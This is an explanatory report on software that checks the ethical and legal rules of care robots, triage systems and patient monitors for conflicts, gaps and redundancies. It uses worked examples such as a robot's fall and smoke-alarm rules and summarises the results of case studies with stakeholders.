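# Automated conflict detection in the ethical and legal rules of autonomous medical systems

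## Medical systems that act on their own, and the rules written for them

Automated conflict detection uses software to search a set of written rules for contradictions and gaps before a machine has to follow them. Researchers, many of them at the universities of York and Toronto, now apply it to the ethical and legal rules of care robots, triage systems and patient monitors. These rules come from stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim on how the system behaves, such as patients, relatives, clinicians, lawyers, regulators and engineers. Their concerns differ, so a rule that one person adds for safety can make another person's privacy rule impossible to follow.

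### What counts as an autonomous medical system

An autonomous medical system is a device or program that takes some care or clinical actions based on its own assessment of the situation, without a person approving each one. Staff may still work alongside it and make the important decisions.

A home-care robot is the clearest example of a medical system that acts on its own. The ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) uses a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm and a camera in its head, to help a person with mild motor and cognitive impairments cook a meal. According to the University of Toronto's account of the project, the robot gives spoken step-by-step instructions, hands over ingredients and utensils, and reminds the user where to find things the robot cannot reach. It can also call for help after a fall, and it does all of this without a person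 approving each action.

Emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, fits the definition less clearly. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)* page describes a proposed system that questions patients, helps them take their own blood pressure, pulse and temperature, and guides them back to the waiting area. An algorithm developed by acute-care clinicians then turns the answers and readings into a report of possible diagnoses and further tests. In the University of York's outline, the report is printed for a health professional to use. The repository calls DAISY "semi-autonomous" because a clinician approves, amends or rejects its findings. The system can question patients and collect readings without approval, but the diagnosis and treatment plan need a clinician's approval. DAISY is not intended for patients who need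 immediate life-saving treatment.

A body sensor network is a group of sensors that continuously track a patient's vital signs, without a robot. The Normative Requirements Repository's *BSN (Body Sensor Network)* page lists an electrocardiograph, a pulse oximeter for blood oxygen, a thermometer and a blood-pressure monitor. It gives the goal as detecting emergencies while the network adapts itself with minimal human intervention. The repository's rule set for the network includes an event called CallAmbulance, so a faulty reading could affect whether an ambulance is called.

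Human carers settle many ethical questions without noticing them. As Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, carers ask before touching someone, close the curtains before undressing them, and check that the room is warm. A robot does these things only if somebody has thought to require them. Its equipment raises further questions, since a camera that lets it detect a fall also films the user and any visitor. A single component can also create legal duties. For example, an operator whose software infers distress from a user's face may have to tell the user about it.

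*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who asks the body sensor network to stop monitoring her while it rates her risk as high. She also asks for privacy and does not consent to anyone raising the alarm. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another blocks the notification. Here a value conflict, a clash between things people care about, has produced a rule conflict, in which no behaviour satisfies all the rules. The value conflict can remain after the rule conflict is resolved. For example, the stakeholders might agree that high risk always overrides the request for privacy and rewrite the rules to match. The rules would then be consistent, but the patient would still have the same reasons to object.

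### How a principle becomes a rule

Under codes of AI ethics, machines should respect privacy, autonomy and well-being, but engineers cannot implement these principles directly. They can use normative requirements, which specify what a system ought or ought not to do on ethical, legal or social grounds. Townsend and colleagues developed a procedure for deriving such requirements from the principles and demonstrated it on a robot that helps people dress at home. Their procedure has shaped most of the later work on checking the requirements.

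The rules depend on a list of what the machine can sense and do, because a rule about anything else would be unusable. Roboticists supply this list. The dressing robot has cameras, speech recognition, a touch screen, a voice and video link to a support team, and control over the lights and curtains. Its user wears a smart watch that detects falls. The list can change as the rules are written, since a rule may require a sensor that the robot lacks.

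Townsend and colleagues start their list of principles with the seven basic duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not doing harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add autonomy, privacy and any principles drawn from the law, professional codes and the customs of the user's community. They do not rank the principles, because they think the most important one depends on the situation and stakeholders have to judge that in each case.

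Each principle then needs a practical proxy that the machine can detect or act on. The proxy for autonomy is assent, a person's agreement to what is about to happen, which the robot can detect by recognizing a spoken yes or no. The proxies for privacy are keeping the user out of sight while undressed and handling personal data properly. Proxies have to be matched in detail to the robot's capabilities. For instance, the robot has a voice-only line to the support team because the user may need help while half dressed, and a video call would show them. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a set of rules about privacy does not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

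The matching produces a preliminary rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This rule supports the user's autonomy, but it exposes a user who is undressed. The stakeholders therefore add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the required action in stated circumstances. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. The stakeholders then review the extended rule. Refusing an instruction may badly upset the user, so they add a second defeater under which the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. For each defeater, they record which principles it supports and which it works against. The second supports autonomy and psychological health but works against privacy.

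People decide that distress should outweigh privacy; the procedure does not compute it. Other people might decide the reverse, because a highly distressed person is badly placed to protect her own privacy. The list of exceptions also has no natural end. For example, another could be added for night-time with the lights off, when open curtains reveal nothing. Townsend and colleagues concede that no one can be sure of having found every defeater, and they advise stopping when further refinement adds no confidence. They present the procedure as a proof of concept.

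### The parts of a SLEEC rule

Rules in this form are called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural matters. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define a small formal language that lets software read these rules. They developed its syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred "when ... then ... unless ..." to a programmer's "if ... then ... else" because it kept rules with several exceptions readable.

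The language is built from events and measures. An event is something that happens or is done at a particular moment, such as a fall or a phone call. A measure is a fact that the system can read when it needs it. A measure's value can be true or false, a number, or a step on a scale such as low, medium and high. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter.

A rule starts with a trigger, the event that makes it apply, and may add a condition on some measures. It then gives the response, an event that must or must not happen, often within a time limit. An "otherwise" clause can name a fallback for a missed deadline. Defeaters come last. If several of them hold at once, the outermost one governs, so distress takes priority over undress in the curtain rule.

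A defeater without a response of its own only removes an obligation. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a shorter curtain rule, under which the robot opens the curtains within 30 minutes of a request "unless underDressed". When the user is underdressed, the robot no longer has to open the curtains, but the rule does not forbid it from doing so. A prohibition has to be stated explicitly, as it is in the version by Townsend and colleagues.

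### ALMI and its rules R1 to R3

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the ALMI robot as its running example. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose the robot's two tasks, which are helping with a simple pasta dish and calling emergency support after a fall or in a fire. The ethical analysis changed the robot's specification as well as its rules. Out of concern for users' autonomy, the researchers added a measure called humanAssents, which the robot uses to check whether a fallen user agrees to a call. The paper prints three of ALMI's rules, while Feng and colleagues count 39 in its larger rule set.

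R1 concerns meals: "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The robot must tell the user about a meal within ten minutes after its scheduled time, or remind them later if they are busy.

R2 has no exceptions and requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of the smoke alarm sounding: "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes".

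R3 deals with falls. Its basic form is "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes". The stakeholders added a defeater about assent, "unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes".

R3 requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor. If the person does not assent to the call, R3 instead forbids the robot from calling emergency support during those four minutes. A later passage of the same paper gives the length of the ban as three minutes, but the rule as printed has four. In the rule language, "not ... within 4 minutes" bans the call for that period. After that, R3 neither requires nor forbids a call.

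Reading the rule in plain English reveals choices that are easy to miss in the notation. The measure humanAssents is either true or false, so an unconscious user who gives no answer counts the same as one who refuses. The timing is also odd. In the logical translation that Feng and colleagues use, a condition takes its value at the moment of the trigger, so the user's answer must be available at the instant of the fall, before the robot has had time to ask. The formal rule is also narrower than an earlier plain-English version on the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* page, in which the robot calls "either caregiver or emergency medical help". The matching formal rule in the repository mentions only the emergency services, although a user who does not want an ambulance might still want the robot to call a caregiver.

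### Four links between values and behaviour

A manufacturer's claim that a robot running on these rules respects its users' values is true only if four separate conditions hold. The fall in the kitchen shows how each could fail.

1. The rules express the values. R3 treats assent as autonomy. A user who is confused after hitting her head may refuse a call that she would want on any other day, and the robot would follow the rule while failing her.
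2. The rules are consistent and sufficient. In every situation some behaviour has to satisfy all of them, and obeying them has to prevent the harms that stakeholders named. A user may fall while something is burning on the stove, and R2 and R3 then both apply to the same phone call.
3. The system obeys the rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design in which the robot finishes fetching ingredients before it responds to a fall, and so calls too late. The fault there lies in the software, and better rules would not cure it.
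4. The system's readings of the world are true. The robot has to recognise a fall as a fall and a mumbled "no" as a refusal. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that sensors supply some measures with high certainty, whereas a system can only infer others, such as distress, from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice.

A conflict checker tests whether the rules are consistent and sufficient, using only their text and no robot. The tool that Feng and colleagues built looks for conflicts, redundancy (a rule that the others already imply), insufficiency (a named harm that can still happen while the system obeys every rule) and over-restrictiveness (rules that rule out something the system is meant to do). It takes the value of humanAssents, true or false, as given and cannot check whether the microphone picked up the speech correctly. It also cannot judge whether a rule is humane. For example,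 a rule set containing only the instruction never to call for help has no contradictions. The insufficiency check would expose the problem only if someone had already listed "a fallen person gets no help" as a harm to prevent.

There is still good reason to check the rules for conflicts early. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a precondition for verifying an autonomous system, and adds that what seems obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to put into requirements. If two rules contradict each other, no robot can obey both. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore compare the rules with one another before comparing a model of the machine with the rules.

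A clean result from a checker is therefore useful but easy to overrate, because it has the authority of a proof but covers only one of the four links. How much assurance does it give about how an autonomous medical system will treat the people in its care, especially when its rules conflict or those people disagree about what matters?

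## What a conflict checker proves about a set of rules

A conflict checker works out which sequences of events a set of written rules allows and searches those sequences for faults. The meaning of a clean result therefore depends on how the checker represents a sequence of events and what it counts as a fault.

Researchers have built two main methods for checking SLEEC rules. N-Check, which Feng and colleagues implemented in a tool named LEGOS-SLEEC, gives the whole rule set to a logic solver. The other method compares rules two at a time with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) presented the first tool for this pairwise method, SLEECVAL, and a larger toolkit, SLEEC-TK, followed.

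### Traces and the behaviour that rules allow

Feng and colleagues describe behaviour as a trace, a finite sequence of moments in time order. For each moment, the trace lists the events that occur, the value of every measure and the time. For example, a short trace for the ALMI robot might show that the robot detects a person on the floor at minute 0, when humanAssents is false, that the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1, and that the robot calls emergency support at minute 5. The trace does not distinguish events that the robot causes from events that happen around it.

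A rule's response is either a duty or a ban, and each has a time window. A trace fulfils the duty "CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes" if the call occurs between the trigger and two minutes later, both ends included. It fulfils a four-minute ban if no call occurs in that window. If a rule has an "otherwise" clause, the fallback's window opens when the first deadline passes. A trace obeys a rule if it fulfils the response every time the trigger occurs while the rule's condition is true. The trace above obeys R3, because the robot makes no call during the ban, but it breaks R2, which requires a call by minute 3.

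A rule set allows every trace that obeys all its rules, so adding a rule either shrinks the set of allowed traces or leaves it unchanged. Because each rule applies only when triggered, a trace in which nothing happens obeys any set of rules. Even two contradictory rules about falls or alarms allow a day on which nobody falls and no alarm sounds. Software that checked only whether the rules allow some trace would never report a conflict, so useful definitions of conflict also include a trigger, a harm or a wanted behaviour.

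### Five kinds of fault

A rule is redundant if removing it leaves the allowed behaviour unchanged. Feng and colleagues give the example of a rule that the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed. They then add two rules that, under the same condition, the robot must signal at once that it will open the curtains and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule is now redundant, because the other two already require the curtains to be opened within 20 minutes of the request. It would not be redundant if the 20-minute limit were 40 minutes.

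A rule has a vacuous conflict if its trigger never occurs in any allowed trace. This happens to the 30-minute rule if another rule bans opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request. Whenever a dressed user asks for the curtains to be open, the robot must break one of the two rules, whatever else has happened that day.

A situational conflict depends on what has happened before. Feng and colleagues define a situation as the complete past up to the moment the rule is triggered, plus any assumptions about the later values of measures, for example that the user stays unconscious. The past must contain no rule violations. If every possible continuation breaks some rule, the triggered rule is in situational conflict. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, in which every situation that triggers the rule puts it in situational conflict.

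Checking whether rules are over-restrictive or insufficient requires more input, because the rules alone do not specify what the system is for or what people fear. Stakeholders supply this as facts. A rule describes what must follow if an event happens, whereas a fact states that the event happens and what the response is. One such fact is that a user falls and the robot stays with her for at least 30 minutes. Suppose the rules require the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall and to leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot then has to leave by minute 25, so no allowed trace contains the wanted behaviour and the rules are over-restrictive.

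A set of rules is insufficient if it allows at least one trace that contains a harm stakeholders named. If that harm is the robot opening the curtains for an underdressed user, the 30-minute curtain rule is insufficient on its own.

### Putting the questions to a solver

N-Check turns these definitions into questions about whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. Programs called solvers can search for such a choice or prove that none exists. The formulas are in first-order logic with relational objects (FOL\*). First-order logic makes statements about "every" or "some" thing of a kind, and in FOL\* those things are records with attributes. For example, a phone call has a time, and a reading of the measures has a time and a value for each measure. Times and other numbers have no upper limit.

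The curtain rule becomes a statement about two kinds of record:

For every request r with underDressed false at time(r), there is an opening o such that time(r) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(r) + 30.

Facts are written as formulas that begin with "there is", and rules as formulas that begin with "for every". An additional axiom prevents any moment from having two different readings of the measures. Feng and colleagues then sketch a proof that a trace with the required properties exists exactly when the combined formula has a solution. The solver's answer about the formula therefore also establishes whether such a trace exists.

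For each kind of fault the software builds a different formula.

| Fault | What the solver receives | Answer that signals the fault | What stakeholders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The other rules, plus a breach of this one | No solution | The rules that already imply it |
| Vacuous conflict | All the rules, plus this rule's trigger | No solution | The clauses that clash |
| Over-restrictiveness | All the rules, plus a wanted behaviour | No solution | The clauses that rule it out |
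| Insufficiency | All the rules, plus a harm | A solution | A trace in which the harm happens |
| Situational conflict | A lawful past that blocks this rule's response | A solution | The past events and the clauses that clash |

For each of the first four faults, a solver that finishes reports the fault if and only if the translated rules contain it. If it reports no vacuous conflict, for example, the translated rules have none. The check for situational conflicts can miss some, because the formula in the last row covers only some of the conflicts that fit the definition.

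### From a proof to the guilty clauses

Stakeholders can read a formula's solution as an example of what the system might do. If no solution exists, the solver produces only a proof of that, which in raw form is of little use to a nurse or a lawyer. N-Check therefore traces the proof back to the words of the rules.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two abstract rules, which are easier to follow as rules about falls. One rule requires the robot to call a caregiver within 10 minutes of a fall. The other requires it to call within 20 minutes of a fall if the user is alone. To test whether the 20-minute rule is redundant, the solver combines the 10-minute rule with a breach of the 20-minute rule and derives a contradiction:

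1. The breach supplies a particular fall, with the user alone and no call in the next 20 minutes.
2. The 10-minute rule applies to that fall, so there is a call within 10 minutes of it.
3. According to the breach, every call comes more than 20 minutes after the fall, including this one.
4. No call can come both within 10 minutes and after more than 20.

The contradiction in the last step follows from the fall, the call and the two time limits. The tool highlights these clauses and leaves out "alone", so a reader can see that the redundancy does not depend on the user being alone.

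Before highlighting anything, the software checks the proof and trims it. It works backwards from the contradiction, keeping only the steps needed to derive it. For instance, a solver might derive A > C from three statements, A > B, B > C and C > 5. C > 5 is unnecessary, so the software drops it and any steps used only to support it.

A situational conflict needs both kinds of explanation. LEGOS-SLEEC first finds the past events that lead to the conflict. It then adds these events to the rules as facts, runs the solver again and highlights the clauses in the resulting proof. The early version displayed the value of every measure at every moment, which stakeholders found excessive. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reduced the display to the measures that appear in the triggers or defeaters of the conflicting rules.

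The highlighting shows where a clash comes from, but people have to choose the remedy. If a ban and a duty collide, people could shorten the ban, extend the deadline or add an exception to either rule. Any of these changes would remove the conflict the solver found, but each would lead to different treatment for the patient.

### Why some situational conflicts escape

To find situational conflicts in general, the solver would have to find a past from which every possible future fails. Because this combines "there is" with "for all", it can't be reduced to asking whether a suitable trace exists. Feng and colleagues use a shortcut that relies on each duty and ban covering one unbroken stretch of time. A duty therefore becomes impossible if a ban on the same event lasts at least until the duty's deadline.

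The software tracks each obligation from when its trigger occurs. An obligation is active while the system has neither fulfilled nor broken it. It is forced if the system has no lawful alternative left, for example because the rule has no "otherwise" clause. It is blocked if a forced obligation of the opposite kind makes it impossible to fulfil. These definitions refer to each other, since whether one obligation is forced can depend on whether its fallback is blocked. The solver expands them only as far as needed. If a rule's whole response is blocked when its trigger occurs, the tool reports a situational conflict.

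The test is sound, which means that every situation it reports is a real conflict under the definition. It is not complete. Feng and colleagues name the cases it misses transitive situational conflicts, and they leave them to future work. In a transitive conflict, no ban yet in force makes the duty impossible, but the rules require a further event that will bring such a ban about. They give an abstract example with four rules. A care robot could meet the same pattern with these:

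- After a fall, the robot calls emergency support within 4 minutes.
- After a fall, it does not call during the first minute, so that the user has a chance to get up.
- After a cry for help, it asks the user what is wrong within 1 minute.
- After asking, it does not call for 5 minutes, so that the user has time to answer.

Suppose the user falls and cries out at minute 0. The robot has to ask its question within the first minute, and it may not call before then. Once it has asked, it may not call until after minute 5, but the deadline for the call is minute 4, so every possible future breaks a rule. At minute 0, however, the only ban in force lasts one minute, which leaves most of the four-minute window open, so the test finds no conflict at that moment.

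Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the tool should still report a conflict at the next step, because once the robot asks its question, the new five-minute ban conflicts with the pending call. The report would not show that the fall and the cry had already made this conflict unavoidable, whenever the robot asked its question. This transitive conflict appears at a later step, but the published proof does not guarantee that every transitive conflict will. A report of no situational conflicts is therefore good evidence that the rules are consistent, but not proof.

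### Comparing the rules in pairs

The alternative method uses tock-CSP, a notation for processes that run side by side and interact through shared events. An event called tock marks the passing of one unit of time. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process that waits for its trigger, reads the measures and then enforces the response. To compare two rules, the software runs both processes in parallel, and any event that both mention must happen in both at the same time. A model checker called FDR then looks for a deadlock, a state in which nothing more can happen.

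The SLEECVAL paper gives a simple example from the dressing robot. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 3 seconds of a request, and another forbids this if the user is undressed. FDR returns a trace with the request, the reading that the user is undressed, and three tocks. The model is then stuck, because no more time can pass under the deadline and the ban forbids opening the curtains.

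Other conflicts block every event while time continues to pass. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe two rules for a firefighting drone with a nearly empty battery and a person nearby. One rule requires the drone to fly home, the other requires it to sound an alarm, and neither has a deadline. In the tock-CSP translation, each rule blocks the other events it mentions until its own response has occurred, so the drone can neither fly home nor sound the alarm. The researchers call this a timed deadlock and check for it separately.

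N-Check would not report a conflict between the drone's rules, because under its definitions a trace in which the drone does both things at once satisfies both rules. When a rule sets no time limit for a response, N-Check requires the response immediately, while tock-CSP allows any delay. Two tools can therefore give different results for the same pair of rules without either being faulty.

The main weakness of comparing rules in pairs is that some faults appear only when three rules are considered together. For example, one rule might require the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a fall or, failing that, call a caregiver within the next 2 minutes. A second rule might ban calls to emergency support for 10 minutes after a fall, and a third might ban calls to the caregiver for the same period. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, so only a check of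 the whole set reveals the conflict. Comparing pairs also fails to show that the curtain rule is redundant, because it follows from the other two rules together but from neither alone.

The pairwise method can also miss conflicts that depend on a measure changing during a run. To give both rules the same facts, the model stores the first value it reads for each measure and reuses it for the rest of the run, so the check cannot represent a user who refuses a call at minute 0 and agrees to one at minute 1. If one rule applies to a refusal and another to a later agreement, the check would miss a clash between them. N-Check uses a separate reading for each moment and has no such restriction.

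FDR also needs every numerical measure to have a limited range. Getir Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example of a suitable range. With that range for temperature, the check would never cover a case where "temperature > 35" is true, and several of the drone's rules contain that condition. Whoever sets the range has to look at the thresholds in the rules first.

Getir Yaman and colleagues chose to check rules in pairs to keep model checking feasible. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. ALMI's 39 rules give 741 pairs, although the software skips any pair with no events in common. The SLEECVAL paper estimates that a set of 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes on a laptop. N-Check took less than a minute on each of its case studies, so speed is a weak reason to check rules in pairs. A better reason is that tock-CSP can also describe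 the robot's software, so engineers can use the same translated rules to test whether the software conforms to them.

### The fall and the smoke alarm

ALMI's rules R2 and R3 illustrate what these definitions mean for a patient. If the user falls and does not agree to a call, R3 bans calls to emergency support for 4 minutes. R2 requires a call within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues report that the pairwise method finds a conflict between the two rules, which they say arises when the alarm sounds within 3 minutes of the fall.

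The rules as printed give a narrower range. Suppose the alarm sounds 3 minutes after the fall. The robot then has until minute 5 to call, and the ban ends at minute 4, so it can wait and still call in time. More generally, suppose the ban lasts b minutes from the fall, the alarm sounds at minute x, and the robot must call within d minutes of the alarm. The robot cannot call lawfully if x + d ≤ b, which means x is between 0 and b − d. With b = 4 and d = 2, the rules conflict if the alarm sounds between 0 and 2 minutes after the fall. If the ban lasted 3 minutes, as the paper's prose says, they would conflict only if it sounded between 0 and 1 minute after the fall.

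Calinescu and colleagues remove the conflict by shortening the ban to 1 minute. Their revised rule, R3', has the defeater "unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute". The repair works if the fall comes first, because the robot has 2 minutes to respond to the alarm and the ban takes up at most 1 of them.

They do not discuss what happens if the alarm comes first. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies the trace semantics of Feng and colleagues to the printed rules. Suppose the alarm sounds y minutes before the user falls and refuses help, and the robot has not yet called. The robot then has d − y minutes left to call, and the ban covers all of that time if d − y ≤ b. Under R3', with d = 2 and b = 1, this happens if y is between 1 and 2. For example, if the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the user falls and refuses a call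 at minute 1.5, R2 requires a call by minute 2, but R3' forbids one until minute 2.5. The clash therefore seems to remain after the repair.

Kolyakov and colleagues use the same pair of rules with different time limits, a ban of 600 seconds and a deadline of 300 seconds. The table gives the calculated results for all versions.

| Version | Ban | Deadline for the call | Clash if the alarm comes after the fall | Clash if the alarm comes first and no call has been made |
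|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 as printed | 4 min | 2 min | 0 to 2 min after | 0 to 2 min before |
| R3 as the prose describes it | 3 min | 2 min | 0 to 1 min after | 0 to 2 min before |
| Kolyakov and colleagues | 10 min | 5 min | 0 to 5 min after | 0 to 5 min before |
| R3' | 1 min | 2 min | None | 1 to 2 min before |

Both tools should be able to detect the remaining clash. Feng and colleagues work through an example with the same structure, in which support staff are on their way and the robot has 30 minutes left to open the curtains when a 30-minute ban on opening them begins. In the tock-CSP work, FDR found a clash in the rules for a drone. The drone had to fly home within a minute of a battery warning, but it set off an alarm 13 seconds later that barred it from going home for 5 minutes. The end points in the table can differ between the tools because tock-CSP permits a call at the instant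 a ban ends.

The robot can avoid the remaining conflict by calling promptly. If it always calls within a minute of a smoke alarm, it will have made the call before a later fall can cause a conflict. Under the original R3, even a prompt robot could be forced to break a rule, because the ban was already in force when the alarm sounded. Both cases count as situational conflicts because traces do not distinguish what the robot does from what happens to it. Engineers have to make that distinction themselves when they read the tool's report.

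Another repair would be to add a measure for an active smoke alarm, so that the ban never begins while the alarm is sounding. Combined with the 1-minute limit, this would deal with a fall during an alarm. It would not have been enough with the original 4-minute ban, because the robot reads its measures at the moment of the fall and the alarm may start a minute later. In describing how to build the robot, Calinescu and colleagues also suggest that its runtime software let a smoke alarm override the ban. That priority is sensible, but it does not appear in R2 or R3', so a checker that reads only these rules cannot account for it.

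The repair also cuts the time a user is guaranteed without a call after refusing one, from 4 minutes under R3 to 1 minute under R3'. After that, the rules neither require nor forbid a call, so the robot may phone for an ambulance 61 seconds after a clear "no". A user who is winded but unhurt may need longer than that to get up. The stakeholders may accept this because a fire can kill her and her neighbours, but the shorter ban applies to every fall, and very few falls happen during a fire.

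### The patient who cannot answer

R3' also changes how the rule handles an unconscious user, whom the original rule treats as refusing. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness, because calling help for an unresponsive person is part of the robot's purpose. The new measure userResponsive limits the ban to people who can refuse. If the user is unresponsive, the defeater no longer applies and the basic rule requires a call within 4 minutes.

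They slightly overstate the original fault when they write that no trace has the robot calling emergency services for her. The ban in the old rule, R3, ends after 4 minutes, so a trace in which the robot calls at minute 5 obeys the rule. But R3 forbids a call in the first 4 minutes, when it may matter most, and doesn't require one afterwards. If stakeholders listed "an unresponsive person lies on the floor for an hour and nobody calls" as a harm, the insufficiency check would find a trace that obeys R3 and contains that harm.

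R3 contains no contradiction in her case, so checking only for conflicts would miss the fault. Fixing it requires a new capability, and Calinescu and colleagues propose that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception system to judge whether the person reacts.

### How to read "unless"

A checker's results hold for its translation of the rules, and the word "unless" has more than one translation. In everyday speech, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests that the curtains stay closed if she is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that this suggestion is not part of the sentence's meaning.

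Troquard and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Paul Grice. If a conclusion is part of a sentence's meaning, the speaker cannot take it back without contradiction. Someone can say that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, then add that she may still attend remotely if she is in Rome. The addition doesn't contradict the original sentence, so that sentence did not mean that Ana stays away when she is in Rome. Following the logician W. V. Quine, Troquard and colleagues translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open whether A holds when B is true. N-Check and the tock-CSP method both treat a bare "unless" this way.

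The disagreement is about rules with several exceptions. Suppose stakeholders extend R1, ALMI's rule about meals, so that the robot informs the user that it is mealtime, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later, unless the user is unwell, in which case it calls a caregiver. What should the robot do if the user is unwell but not occupied?

In Feng and colleagues' translation, the last exception applies to everything before it, so the robot calls a caregiver. The tock-CSP translation gives the same result because it tests the last exception first. In Troquard and colleagues' translation, the second exception modifies the first, so it matters only if the first also holds. The user is not occupied, so the robot announces the meal.

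Their main example, the curtain rule with its exceptions for undress and distress, gives the same result under both readings. If the user is dressed but highly distressed, the robot must open the curtains either way, because the basic response and the last exception both require it. When the responses differ, as they do in the extended meal rule, whether a conflict exists can depend on the reading. For example, another rule might forbid calls to the caregiver at mealtimes if the user is not occupied. This rule conflicts with the meal rule whenever an unoccupied user is unwell under the reading of Feng and colleagues, but never under that of Troquard and colleagues.

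Both readings are reasonable English. A safety exception such as illness should probably apply whether or not the user is busy, which favours the reading used in the checking tools. An exception that qualifies another exception, such as distress in an undressed user, fits the nested reading better. In the rule language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, stakeholders can use curly brackets to show what an exception applies to, so they can express either meaning if they know they have to choose.

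Troquard and colleagues also intend a different use for their translation, in which the robot itself reasons with the rules, using standard logic-programming software to work out its obligations from what it senses. Their general pattern for a rule can represent the robot's duty to open the curtains for a dressed user. But the pattern has no time limits, so it cannot represent the conflict between R2 and R3, which exists only because a 4-minute ban outlasts a 2-minute deadline.

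## What case studies with stakeholders found

Proofs can establish which faults a checker can find, but not how often those faults occur in the rules people write. The main evidence on their frequency comes from nine case studies by Feng and colleagues, in which a small group of ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others wrote 233 rules and then used LEGOS-SLEEC to search them for faults.

### Who wrote the rules

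Eight people took part: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in teams of two to five, each with at least one technical and one non-technical member. Four of the nine systems provide health or personal care, namely the ALMI robot, the body sensor network (BSN), the dressing robot (called DressAssist in the study) and the triage system DAISY. The other five are a forest-protection agent, software that helps self-driving cars give way to emergency vehicles, an industrial robot that works beside people, a program that checks data-processing agreements against EU privacy law, and SafeSCAD, which monitors a driver's attention.

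Each team wrote its rules, then met to review, discuss and agree on them. The tool's developers joined only after that, for one session per system, in which the stakeholders examined every fault the tool reported, decided whether it was real or spurious, and tried to repair the real ones. Every fault in the results had therefore already passed a review by the people who wrote the rules. Feng and colleagues put the total effort at about 140 hours.

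### What the tool found

The stakeholders accepted 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 insufficiencies as real. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, and Feng and colleagues confirmed this with an older tool, AutoCheck. They credit the manual review for the absence of vacuous conflicts. These conflicts do not depend on circumstances, so a careful reader has a good chance of noticing them.

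The four health and care systems account for 125 of the rules.

| System | Rules | Defeaters | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Real insufficiencies | Spurious insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BSN | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DressAssist | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DAISY | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 71 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The paper's totals do not agree. The accepted faults in one table add up to 68 across all nine systems, those in the table of repairs add up to 63, and the abstract gives 62. The two tables differ on the self-driving car software (15 faults against 11) and on DressAssist (2 against 1). Kolyakov and colleagues, looking back on an exercise that also produced 233 rules, report 40 faults and list a doctor in place of one of the engineers. Neither paper explains the differences, so no single total should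 be quoted as exact.

Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures, out of 20 or more in most of the rule sets. To notice a conflict, a person reading the rules would have had to imagine that exact combination of circumstances, which helps explain why the manual review missed these conflicts.

The health and care rules had about one conflict for every 25 rules, compared with one for every 7 in the other five systems. SafeSCAD alone had 8 of the 20 conflicts, so the difference may be due more to one difficult rule set than to the medical setting. The stage of development may also matter, since the three systems still at the design stage had 28 real faults in 60 rules, while the six more advanced ones had 40 in 173. This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation that developers had already resolved many issues in the existing systems.

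### Why gaps outnumbered contradictions

A single permitted trace is enough for an insufficiency, but a conflict requires a duty and a ban on the same event, and few rule sets contain many such pairs. Only three of the ALMI rules in the Normative Requirements Repository contain a ban. They ban calling the emergency services when a fallen user does not assent, showing stored data to an unauthorised person, and handing dangerous objects to an unpredictable user. No rule requires the robot to show the data or hand over the objects, so a duty and a ban can conflict only over the emergency call.

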